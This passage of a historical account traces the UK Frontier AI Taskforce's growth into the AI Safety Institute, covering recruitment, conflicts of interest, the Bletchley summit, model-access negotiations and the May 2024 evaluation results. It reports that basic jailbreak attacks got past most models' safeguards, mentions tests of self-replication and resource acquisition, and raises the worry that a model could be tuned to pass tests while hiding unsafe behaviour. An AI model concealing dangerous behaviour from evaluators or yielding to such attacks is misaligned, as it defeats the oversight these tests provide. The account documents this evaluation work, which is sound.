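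The best-documented relaxation of the hiring rules came after the Taskforce had become AISI. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the researchers it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission agreed to try "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition if the roles and interviews met set conditions. It monitored the results and then allowed DSIT more exceptions. Many of the department's exceptions in 2024 were for short-term technical staff at the institute, according to DSIT's *Response* to a request for information. A list from the Civil Service Commission (2025) includes a head of testing appointed for 24 months.

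The institute had to make a business case and report regularly, and it earned more freedom as the regulator came to trust it. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, similarly writes in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government fell over time, because people who get results by doing things differently tend to receive more freedom. Sunak's backing got the unit started, but some of its later freedom depended on its record, and a prime minister's order doesn't seem to explain the change.

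Pay was harder to fix, because leading machine-learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year in industry. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), published in early September, Hogarth said that neither budget nor competition from technology companies had been a barrier to attracting talent, and that a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. But on 30 October, in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he called persuading leading researchers to join "the hardest challenge we have faced" and admitted that the government could not compete on pay. Perhaps the most willing people had joined first, or perhaps he had played down the difficulty in the interview.

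Neither progress report mentions an exemption from civil service pay rules. Hogarth worked without pay. By 2026 staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. That is high for a civil servant, but some of the people earning it had turned down pay packages worth millions.

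There is no sign that security clearance was waived either. In 2023/24 the regulator recorded breaches at the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office because recruiters had changed the clearance level for a job after advertising it, so a department could not quietly lower the requirement. The Taskforce got some of its security expertise by appointing people who already worked in national security to its advisory board.

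The Taskforce appears to have been unusually fast at procurement. Officials normally have to hold a competition before awarding public money or explain why they did not. When Westgarth worked on OpenBind, a project to produce data for AI drug discovery, colleagues spent months asking why the department wanted to fund it directly and whether the award broke the rules on subsidies, even though the project's backers included a Nobel laureate. Hogarth announced his first four partner organisations eleven weeks into the job, and had eleven by the end of October. His reports don't explain how he chose them or what the government paid, and some of the partnerships may have involved little money, so it is impossible to tell whether the Taskforce bypassed the usual rules or followed them quickly.

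### The people who came

Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became the Taskforce's research director. As an established scientist, he could vouch for the quality of its programme to other academics. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge and Rajkumar's PhD supervisor, helped plan the research before the summit. His group worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

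Rajkumar had more influence than his junior position suggests. Hogarth credited him with shaping many of the government's early efforts on AI safety, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) describes him as a leading figure behind the summit. He was evidently very useful to the department because it had no other technical person who could explain the subject to ministers.

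Jade Leung arrived from OpenAI in October. She had led the company's work on governing artificial general intelligence, including how to regulate frontier models and what safety procedures companies should follow. The TIME journalist Billy Perrigo reports that she took a big pay cut. She later became the institute's chief technology officer, responsible for designing its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

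Rumman Chowdhury joined at about the same time to work on social harms. She had led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter and helped run a large public event where volunteers attacked AI models to find weaknesses. Her appointment and the secondments from the Collective Intelligence Project show that Hogarth did not recruit only people worried about extinction.

Hogarth built the original team without Irving, who left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute and started in April 2024.

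The advisory board had seven initial members. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and winner of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, gave the board scientific standing. Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's alignment team for language models and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. Three members came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to represent everyday uses of AI. Matt Clifford was vice-chair.

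The recruits' backgrounds give some support to the structural explanation. Gal and Krueger were already at British universities, Leung had written her doctoral thesis at Oxford, and other recruits had worked at DeepMind. GCHQ had existed for a century. But all this expertise was already there in spring 2023, when DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, so it had not been enough on its own to produce a team.

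### Hogarth's Anthropic stake and the other conflicts

Hogarth had invested in more than fifty AI companies. DSIT decided that four of these investments conflicted directly with his new job: Anthropic, the image-model developer Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company. DSIT had not considered that stake a conflict, but Faculty was one of the Taskforce's partners by October.

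The agreement set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value when he sold them. Otherwise he could have profited by delaying the sale, or from anything the Taskforce did that improved investors' opinion of Anthropic. He also promised not to share confidential information with his outside interests and to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest.

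Selling his stake in Anthropic cost Hogarth a large potential gain. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 there was talk of a $900 billion valuation. Hogarth told the *New York Times* that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all". It is hard to argue that he took the job to make money from Anthropic.

He remained a partner at Plural, the venture capital fund he had co-founded. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Taskforce's scope, and to have no direct economic interest in those companies except small passive holdings through a collective fund. Still, a technology investor who sees up close where frontier models are heading learns things that could help him professionally, even if he passes on no secrets.

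Selling shares did not answer the critics' broader complaint, that people with careers or money in the AI industry would share the companies' worries and be reluctant to upset them. The Citizens went through the Taskforce's advisers one by one. It criticised Bengio because Google had given several million dollars to Mila, the large research institute he ran in Montreal, but this was weak evidence that Google influenced his advice to the British government. The criticism of Krueger was that he had received about $2.3 million from funders connected to effective altruism. Byline Times wrote that he had received it "personally", though research grants normally pay for students and equipment.

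Christiano's case was more serious. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company. The Taskforce he was advising also chose ARC Evals as one of its first partners, and ARC Evals was run by ARC, which he had co-founded.

The taskforce still had a good reason to choose ARC Evals, which had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Very few organisations had done that, and a taskforce that refused to work with anyone connected to the industry would have had hardly anyone to hire. This justifies using such people, but not keeping quiet about their interests. Hogarth promised in his report that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts, but the department did not explain to Byline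 Times what that meant in practice.

The complaint about careers came up again in September 2026, when Clifford took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the government's research funding agency, but resigned after Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called the plan a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). His new job shows a limit of the approach DSIT took with Hogarth, since an official who sells his shares may still benefit from a future job with an AI company. It is not evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic in 2023.

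### A new name and an odd measure of progress

On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth attributed the change to the risks of the most advanced systems, such as helping attackers write software or design biological weapons. The new name fitted the work better, because the old one referred to a technology that the government had originally wanted to build and adopt. The unit's legal position and budget did not change.

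Hogarth compared his progress reports to the updates that start-ups send their investors. They were also recruitment advertisements, and each asked researchers to apply, so he had every reason to make the Taskforce look successful. They contain these figures:

| Date in 2023 | Researchers | Combined experience in frontier AI | Partner organisations | Computing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1 | 3 years | None announced | None announced |
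| 7 September | Number not given | More than 50 years | 4, plus work with Redwood Research and RAND | Infrastructure arranged with No 10's data science team |
| 30 October | Number not given | 150 years | 11 | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, announced but not yet built |

The rise from 3 years of experience to 150 is impressive, and Hogarth deserves some credit for choosing a measure in public and reporting it twice. But total years of experience is a strange measure, because ten professors and fifty recent graduates could both add up to 150 years and be good at very different things. Hogarth didn't explain whether someone who worked one day a week counted for as much as a full-time engineer. He also described the tripling of the total as a tripling of the team's "capacity", which assumes that a researcher with fifteen years of experience can do five times as much as one with three.

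It is also unclear what counted as experience in frontier AI. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers by spring 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. If the team was no bigger than that in October 2023, its members had an average of at least five years of experience each. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2 in 2018, so much of the total was probably general machine learning research, which is useful but different from testing dangerous models.

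The biggest problem is that years of experience measure a testing body's inputs rather than its output. Hogarth could have assembled a team with 150 years of combined experience without completing a single evaluation. The number of full-time researchers and a list of the tests they could run would have been more informative and probably less flattering.

Sunak's government could solve the computing problem with money and time. The Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, which would give public researchers thousands of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Hogarth accepted that Britain could not match companies that spent $100 million on training a single model, but he argued that a government could still do safety research well because it cost much less.

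In September, Hogarth wrote that the AI companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", but when TIME asked what access the government had secured, if any, he declined to go into detail. At the end of October, two days before the summit, he was still describing work with the companies to secure access. Sunak could move an official out of his own office and have a supercomputer built in Bristol, but he had no power to make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind give the government access to their models.

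## November 2023: the Bletchley Park summit and the founding of the AI Safety Institute

Sunak could not order the AI companies to open their models to government testers, so he invited their chiefs to a summit to ask them. He held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house near London where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes in the Second World War. That same week, he made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

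### Doubts in Whitehall and the invitation to China

On *Tools and Weapons*, Sunak summed up his officials' nervousness about the summit with the line "That's brave, Prime Minister", from a television comedy in which civil servants call a decision brave when they expect it to end badly. He promised them he would speak to other leaders himself. President Biden agreed to send Vice President Harris, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported the idea from the start. Sunak's summit team then toured capitals and company headquarters. By the end of October, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, British ministers or senior officials had dealt with more than 30 countries.

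The officials had good reason to worry. Gill (2023) points out in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, that important guests confirmed very late. He thinks the summit's eventual results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible only about a week before it began. If Sunak's recollection is right, the civil service would probably not have attempted the summit without him, which favours the leadership explanation.

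Some Conservative MPs opposed inviting China. Ritchie and colleagues report that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but did not know whether Beijing would accept an invitation. Sunak later called leaving China out the "path of least resistance". He discussed the invitation with Biden, the American secretary of state and the national security adviser. He argued that China was developing the technology with or without an invitation, and that its leaders had reason to fear the same dangers.

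Sunak invited China to only part of the summit. China joined the wider discussions and signed the main declaration, a general warning, but Sunak kept it out of the separate talks on testing between the companies and a smaller group of friendly governments. In his closing speech he said that those who had opposed the invitation, and those who had predicted that China would never agree to anything, "were wrong". China had signed at Bletchley, but it did not sign the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul six months later.

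### Why Sunak wanted tests and not a law

Sunak set out his reasoning in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. The government had just taken what he called the highly unusual step of publishing its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Most of the dangers he listed were existing threats that AI could make worse: chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He mentioned loss of control over a superintelligent AI last, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and said that some experts thought it would never happen.

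Sunak argued for acting despite the uncertainty, because the consequences of a catastrophe would be "incredibly serious" and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of one. People buy insurance for a similar reason, since a small chance of losing everything can justify a modest payment.

But the same argument would justify some spending on almost any imaginable catastrophe. Sunak relied on the developers and experts to show that this one deserved attention, although the developers had commercial interests and the experts disagreed. His argument works better as a case for the testing team he was funding, which was cheap by government standards and might help to find out whether the danger was real. Strict regulation would be expensive if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

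"The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," Sunak said. He said that the government had a presumption in favour of encouraging innovation, as a point of principle, and that it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Better testing would eventually remove the second reason, but a minister who believed the first could go on refusing to legislate whatever the tests found.

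A week later he seemed to lean towards the second. According to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he said at the end of the summit that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws. His government went a little further in February 2024, predicting that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but it still did not propose any.

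Critics pointed out that Sunak's remedy fell short of the problem he described. He had complained that companies were "marking their own homework", but one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought he seemed content to let them continue. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements. They had a point, since only a law can force a company to act on a danger that testing finds. AISI would at least give the government its own assessment of the companies' models, which it did not have before.

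Sunak was still interested in economic growth. He told the Royal Society that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and he announced another £100 million, equal to the Taskforce's funding, for using AI against previously incurable diseases.

### What governments and companies agreed

| Agreement | Who took part | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | A shared warning about frontier AI, and cooperation on studying its risks |
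| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China | Support for outside testing of frontier models before and after release |
| "State of the Science" report | The countries at the summit | A summary of research on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio |
| Further summits | South Korea and France as hosts | A meeting in Seoul in May 2024, then one in Paris in February 2025 |

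Sunak had wanted the declaration to describe AI as capable of catastrophe. A draft that Bloomberg saw, and Fortune (2023) reported, warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of these models. The final text, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), referred to "serious, even catastrophic" harm from their "most significant" capabilities. Negotiators had softened the description of the capabilities, but Sunak kept the word "catastrophic", and both the United States and China accepted it. The signatories also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the issues to address, and left each country free to regulate as it liked.

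The testing statement mattered more for evaluation capacity. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders test the frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public testing teams, and to share results where this was safe. The British government said this meant companies would no longer be solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

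Taken literally, the statement gave Britain a clear role only in testing Google DeepMind's models, because most other leading developers were American. Another clause preserved governments' right to look after their citizens wherever companies released a model, so Britain could still ask to test American models.

But the institute could only ask companies for access to their models. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding, and Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, found the details of early access "light". In 2026 Sunak remembered it as an agreement that companies would share models with the new institutes before release, but the statement was weaker. The participants acknowledged that somebody should rigorously assess new models before and after release, and expressed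 a "shared ambition" to work together. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak separately welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen" Britain's access, but gave no terms.

Sunak also came up with the idea for the science report, which he took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate research for governments. Under the plan in the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio and a group of academics would summarise existing research without recommending policies, and representatives of the participating countries would advise them. Leaving out policy recommendations made it easier for countries with very different laws to support the same report. Britain would provide the secretariat, which DSIT decided to house in AISI.

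### How a summit could help build a testing team

Britain's testing team predated the summit, as Sunak had funded the Taskforce in April and set its new purpose by June. The summit may have helped the team grow and made it harder to abandon.

There is good evidence that the summit's deadline prompted people to act. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argues in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that deadlines matter in bureaucracies, and he counts the big technology companies as bureaucracies. The Taskforce had to prepare ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress for the opening day. Martin also thinks the summit may have pushed the United States to act, because the White House published its most detailed AI policy just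 before the summit and announced an American institute during it.

Whether the deadline improved the Taskforce's testing is less clear. A team can prepare an alarming ten-minute demonstration for ministers without being able to evaluate a new model thoroughly. On 2 November, AISI's first milestone was still to build an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models. The deadline produced demonstrations and probably led some researchers to join earlier, though nobody can know how many would have joined anyway.

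In September, Michelle Donelan asked AI companies to describe their safety policies. Six published theirs on 27 October, five days before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published its own suggestions the same day, including that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities to watch for and at what level they would slow down or pause their work. The timing suggests that the summit gave companies a reason to cooperate, since refusing would have been awkward for a company whose chief was about to meet world leaders.

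The companies' policies varied in quality. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rated those of Anthropic and OpenAI as the best, Google DeepMind's as much worse and Meta's as worse still. The post names seven companies that the government had asked for policies, including Inflection AI, which was missing from the government's list of six. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the 42 practices the government had recommended and found that the leading companies were not meeting them.

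Publishing a policy is also much easier for a company than giving access to an unreleased model. The companies had promised that access in June, and the summit did not settle what the promise meant. On 26 October, Sunak told the Royal Society that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access", although the Taskforce was still working to secure it. The summit's more lasting benefit may have been the relationships people formed around it, which the testing body needed because it depended on goodwill. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested that these relationships were arguably as important as the commitments. Many of the ministers, executives and researchers at the summit were meeting for the first time.

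Hogarth used the summit to recruit. In September he told researchers that the approaching summit made it "a critical moment to influence AI Safety", and in October he wrote that the government could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission". On a trip to California he met people who had been urging their friends to join. In February 2024 he announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that the institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Its new recruits included Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, who would lead its research on AI's effects on society.

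None of this proves that anyone joined because of the summit. The government announced in the same few days that the Taskforce would become permanent, which may have mattered more to people deciding whether to leave a good job.

Sunak also promised publicly, in his closing speech and again in the testing statement, that the institute would work to have its evaluation process ready before companies released their next generation of models in 2024. People could soon check whether he had kept his word, because the models would come out and the other governments would meet again in Seoul. The science report gave AISI a job that other countries had agreed to support. Abandoning the institute would therefore have embarrassed Britain abroad, and more so as other countries set up similar bodies. By November 2024 the AI Safety Institute counted ten such institutes in an international network.

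This is the most plausible way the summit protected AISI, but also the least well documented. There is no record of a minister who wanted to cut the institute and held back because of Bletchley.

### The Taskforce becomes an institute

DSIT published the institute's founding paper on the second day of the summit. "As of today, the Taskforce will become the AI Safety Institute," it announced. The Taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, Hogarth stayed as chair, the advisory board remained, and DSIT began looking for a chief executive.

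AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise", so that a sudden jump in what AI could do would not catch Britain or the rest of the world unprepared. In her foreword, Donelan called ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch shocked the United States in 1957. This mission suited a body with no power to stop companies, because AISI could succeed by warning ministers in time, even if a company then ignored the warning.

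AISI's three functions were evaluation, basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The research covered better evaluation methods and neglected ways of making AI systems safer. DSIT thought AISI might act as a trusted go-between for AI companies, because competition law and trade secrets limit what rivals can tell one another.

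The conversion also completed the change Sunak had begun in June. Other parts of DSIT took over the Taskforce's original jobs of spreading AI through public services and building up Britain's own capabilities, so AISI no longer had to promote AI while looking for its dangers.

AISI had no regulatory powers, and its access to models was uncertain. In June the companies had promised the Taskforce access, and the department could say only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. No act of Parliament gave AISI a right to see models or guaranteed that it would exist the following year, because the government had set it up in a week.

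DSIT's promise of yearly funding to the end of the decade was not firm either, because it depended on AISI showing that it still needed the money. The paper gave no annual figure and named nobody to judge whether the need continued. An election was due by January 2025, so Sunak was mostly promising money that another government would have to find. A later chancellor could decide that the need had passed and cut the budget without formally breaking the promise. The promise still let recruits hope for more than a year's work and gave AISI a strong reason to prove itself useful quickly.

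### Did catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The day before Sunak's speech, a panel of experts met in the same building and complained that talk of extinction was distracting people from harm AI was already doing. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that Ben Brooks of Stability AI objected to a focus on "a small basket of speculative risks" instead of the many everyday ones. Gina Neff of Cambridge University worried that a few companies would control the economy, and said this was not on the summit's agenda. Other speakers raised the treatment of workers who label data for AI models. Trade unions complained that Sunak had left them out of the summit, although employers were already bringing AI into workplaces.

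Martin supported the summit but shared part of this worry. He recalled that a decade or two earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11". They put effort into a threat that hardly materialised and gave too little attention to badly made software, which led to theft, intimidation and disruption every day. He feared they would make the same mistake with AI, because governments can only do so much.

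Parts of Sunak's speech supported the critics. He praised the use of AI to catch benefit fraud and clear government paperwork, uses in which a biased or unreliable system can hurt ordinary people. AISI was not going to check most such systems, because its remit covered only frontier models and narrower systems with high potential for harm.

Hogarth replied that the summit had concentrated on frontier AI "very deliberately", because those were the most capable models. But one of his team's four demonstrations was about harm to society, and the founding paper included tests for bias, psychological harm and effects on democracy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought the declaration showed real, if high-level, progress towards agreement on a wide range of risks. This evidence shows that the organisers considered present harms, but not that those harms got a fair share of the money or staff.

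In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later examined part of the dispute, whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about its present dangers. According to the University of Zurich, people remained alert to present threats even after apocalyptic warnings. Hoes wrote in a post that the study's 10,800 participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay that quotes the post, argues from this result that the "distraction" claim is untrue.

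That is too strong for Martin's version of the claim, because survey participants can easily worry about two things at once, but ministers have limited time to work on them. The British evidence on money is mildly reassuring. Sunak did not take the £100 million from a programme against discrimination, since it had been meant for infrastructure and wider use of AI in public services. Nor did he favour catastrophic risks in legislation, since he passed no AI law on either those or everyday harms. It is impossible to tell whether ministers would have done more about bias and jobs without the summit.

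Other critics thought that the summit was mainly about Sunak. After it ended, he interviewed Elon Musk on stage, which Martin called a "silly decision". Gill found the conversation oddly deferential, and thought the whole effort showed a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy" and perhaps hoping for a future job in Silicon Valley. Sunak later became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. But Gill also doubted that voters would notice the summit much, so it was a poor way to win an election that Sunak was expected to lose. He may well have been motivated partly by his legacy, which would also help explain why he made the Taskforce permanent before that election instead of leaving the decision to the winner.

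## November 2023 to December 2024: access to models and the first tests

AISI inherited the companies' vague promise of "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, this could have meant handing over a new model's weights, or installing the model on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or biological weapons. It could also have meant sending testers a link to a model on the company's own machines, where its staff could read everything the testers typed.

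### The request for the weights

British negotiators asked AI companies for their models' weights. Someone who has a model's weights can study how it works internally, retrain it, and run it on a computer the developer never sees. The weights are also the most valuable thing an AI company owns, and the companies would not consider sharing them. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. Even if Britain had kept the weights safe, giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones.

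Relations became strained. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests by typing questions to a model and reading its answers, so they dropped the request. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They had also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered far more than winning the argument, because AISI could not do its job without them.

The government asked for the weights of frontier models too early, before it knew how to use them. AISI lacked the infrastructure and expertise to search them for dangers. But Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could only happen inside the companies, at least with the access AISI had then. He said AISI would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

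Testing on the companies' computers also meant that a company might be able to watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them while hiding unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI's staff agreed not to type classified information into the models.

The testers worked around the second restriction by asking about something similar but harmless. Irving argued, for example, that a model that can design advanced experiments for a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This is convincing for general laboratory skills, but less so for facts about a particular weapon, which may be exactly what is secret. Classified knowledge was the government's best argument for doing its own testing, but its experts could use that knowledge only to choose questions and judge answers, and could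 not put it in the questions. AISI also had to trust what the companies said about the logs.

Sunak's backing explains AISI's staff and money much better than its access to models, because he had little to bargain with. He could offer the companies publicity and a seat beside world leaders, but they had already had both by November 2023. A threat of legislation might have persuaded them to give more, but he had ruled out rushing to regulate, and Britain had very little legal power over companies that were American or American-owned.

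### Who let the testers in

In February 2024 Hogarth announced that AISI had begun testing models from leading companies before release. The chancellor's spring Budget mentioned a test of one unnamed frontier model, probably Gemini Ultra, then Google's most powerful model. Three people told TIME that AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the testers found no significant risks that were not already known.

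Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were already among the companies pressing AISI to work faster, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. They wanted to know how long a test would take and what would happen if it found a flaw. These were fair questions because a delayed launch is expensive and AISI had no power to order a repair. AISI was also short of capacity. It admitted that month that it could not test "all released models" and would concentrate on the most advanced, according to a *Guardian* interview with Marc Warner that his company, Faculty, republished. Warner thought AISI should set standards that other governments and companies could test against, because that would scale better.

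In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to models before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, the research group behind the 2023 extinction statement, summarised the companies' explanations in its newsletter. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, the most powerful language model then available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others in the industry worried that testing could leak trade secrets and slow releases.

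It is not certain that the companies had broken a promise, though the newsletter concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests. A week after the Bletchley summit, the government welcomed "commitments" from the companies to allow testing before release, in a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), which republishes parliamentary records. Matt Clifford described the agreement to MPs in similar terms. The text published at the summit, however, contained only a "shared ambition" to work together. In the newsletter's comments, one reader thought the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and broken its spirit, and pointed out that none of them had told reporters there was no such agreement. Another suspected that there had never been any agreement beyond the vague summit text.

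The second reader's explanation fits the documents better. If it is right, Sunak's government is partly to blame, because it overstated to Parliament what the companies had signed up to.

MPs could not settle the matter because ministers would not name the models. On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Michelle Donelan whether AISI had seen the models companies were about to release. She replied that it was testing models before and after release, but that their names were "highly commercially sensitive", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). She expected the developers to act on any risks AISI found.

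In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that a lack of access, if true, would undermine AISI's mission. The committee asked the government to list the models it had tested, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made changes or declined to. It also asked the government to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* that DSIT did not answer its question about whether the department had tested every model the companies had agreed to share.

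An election delayed the formal reply until January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin, the new government was by then still working on access agreements with the developers and planned a law to put AISI on a statutory footing.

Anthropic had become more cooperative long before that. In June 2024 AISI tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and shared the results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that month, welcomed the test but said AISI had probably received only the shallowest kind of access. Its reason was that Anthropic had not mentioned letting testers turn safety filters down or off, as Google DeepMind had done for some outside testers. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the level of access matters because a tester who meets a refusal can't easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or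 is declining to use it, and somebody with more time may find out after release.

The timing of the June test fits poorly with the leadership explanation. Sunak was campaigning in an election he was expected to lose, so he had less to offer a foreign company than at any time since the Downing Street meeting. Anthropic may have cooperated because the April press reports embarrassed it, or because AISI had become good enough at testing to be useful to it. Google DeepMind's earlier cooperation slightly supports the structural explanation, since DeepMind was the only one of the three companies with its headquarters in London.

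### The results of May 2024

On 20 May 2024 AISI published its first test results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five large language models that the public could already use, so it needed no one's permission. It identified each model by a colour instead of its name, and it did not run every test on every model.

| What AISI tested | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyber-attacks | 83 public hacking puzzles for school pupils, 12 for university students, 10 private ones | The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
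| Knowledge of chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions | Most models did about as well as human experts |
| Working without supervision | Software tasks that take an expert less than an hour, and others that could take from four hours to 20 | Two models completed 20 to 40% of the short tasks; no model completed a long one |
| Strength of safeguards | Harmful questions, from a public collection and a private one | Under simple attacks, all four models tested complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts |

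The chemistry and biology test had the most careful comparison with people. Experts wrote the questions and AISI kept them private, so that no model could have memorised the answers in training. Some questions imitated those a novice might ask, including mistaken assumptions, and others imitated those of a specialist trying to work faster. The questions covered textbook biology, biology that requires research papers or laboratory experience, advanced chemistry, and the use of laboratory robots. Models and people wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

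The human comparison group had PhDs or relevant work experience. They could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. AISI ran each model five times and averaged the results.

Most of the models matched the experts. The "Yellow" model gave incomplete answers more often than the experts did, and "Green" was slightly weaker overall. "Purple" beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, models sometimes used commands that did not exist.

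Another AI model did the marking. In a check against human markers, it marked a wrong answer as correct less than 1% of the time, but it was less reliable at awarding partial credit. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, human markers agreed with each other at 0.8 and with the automatic marker at 0.52.

"PhD-level" is a fair description of the answers, but it is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. The questions tested a model's knowledge, and making a weapon also takes practical skill, materials and patience. AISI accepted this, and was already running trials to compare how people performed tasks with an AI model's help with how others performed them without it. The human group that answered the questions was also small, with two experts for each textbook question and three for each question on chemistry or laboratory robots.

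The models did about as well on the ten private hacking puzzles as on the public ones, so they probably were not repeating solutions they had seen in training.

The testers also had to show that failures came from the model rather than from their own software. A model working without supervision needs software that lets it write code, run it and read the result, and bad software makes a good model perform poorly. AISI tried its version on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, and scored 25%, just ahead of one leading rival and behind the best, which scored 32%. The models were therefore probably responsible for their failures on long tasks, although a better team might have got slightly more out of them. They tended to plan well but not check their work.

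The tests of safeguards gave the most worrying result. The companies had trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's staff overcame that training with attacks they called basic. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the quality of the models' answers. One model complied with up to 28% of the private harmful questions without any attack. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

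But AISI identified the models only by colour, so a hospital or a bank could not tell which one had the weakest safeguards, and journalists could not ask its developer why. Anonymity probably helped AISI keep the companies' goodwill, but it also removed the public pressure that might have led them to strengthen their safeguards.

### Inspect, San Francisco and a bigger team

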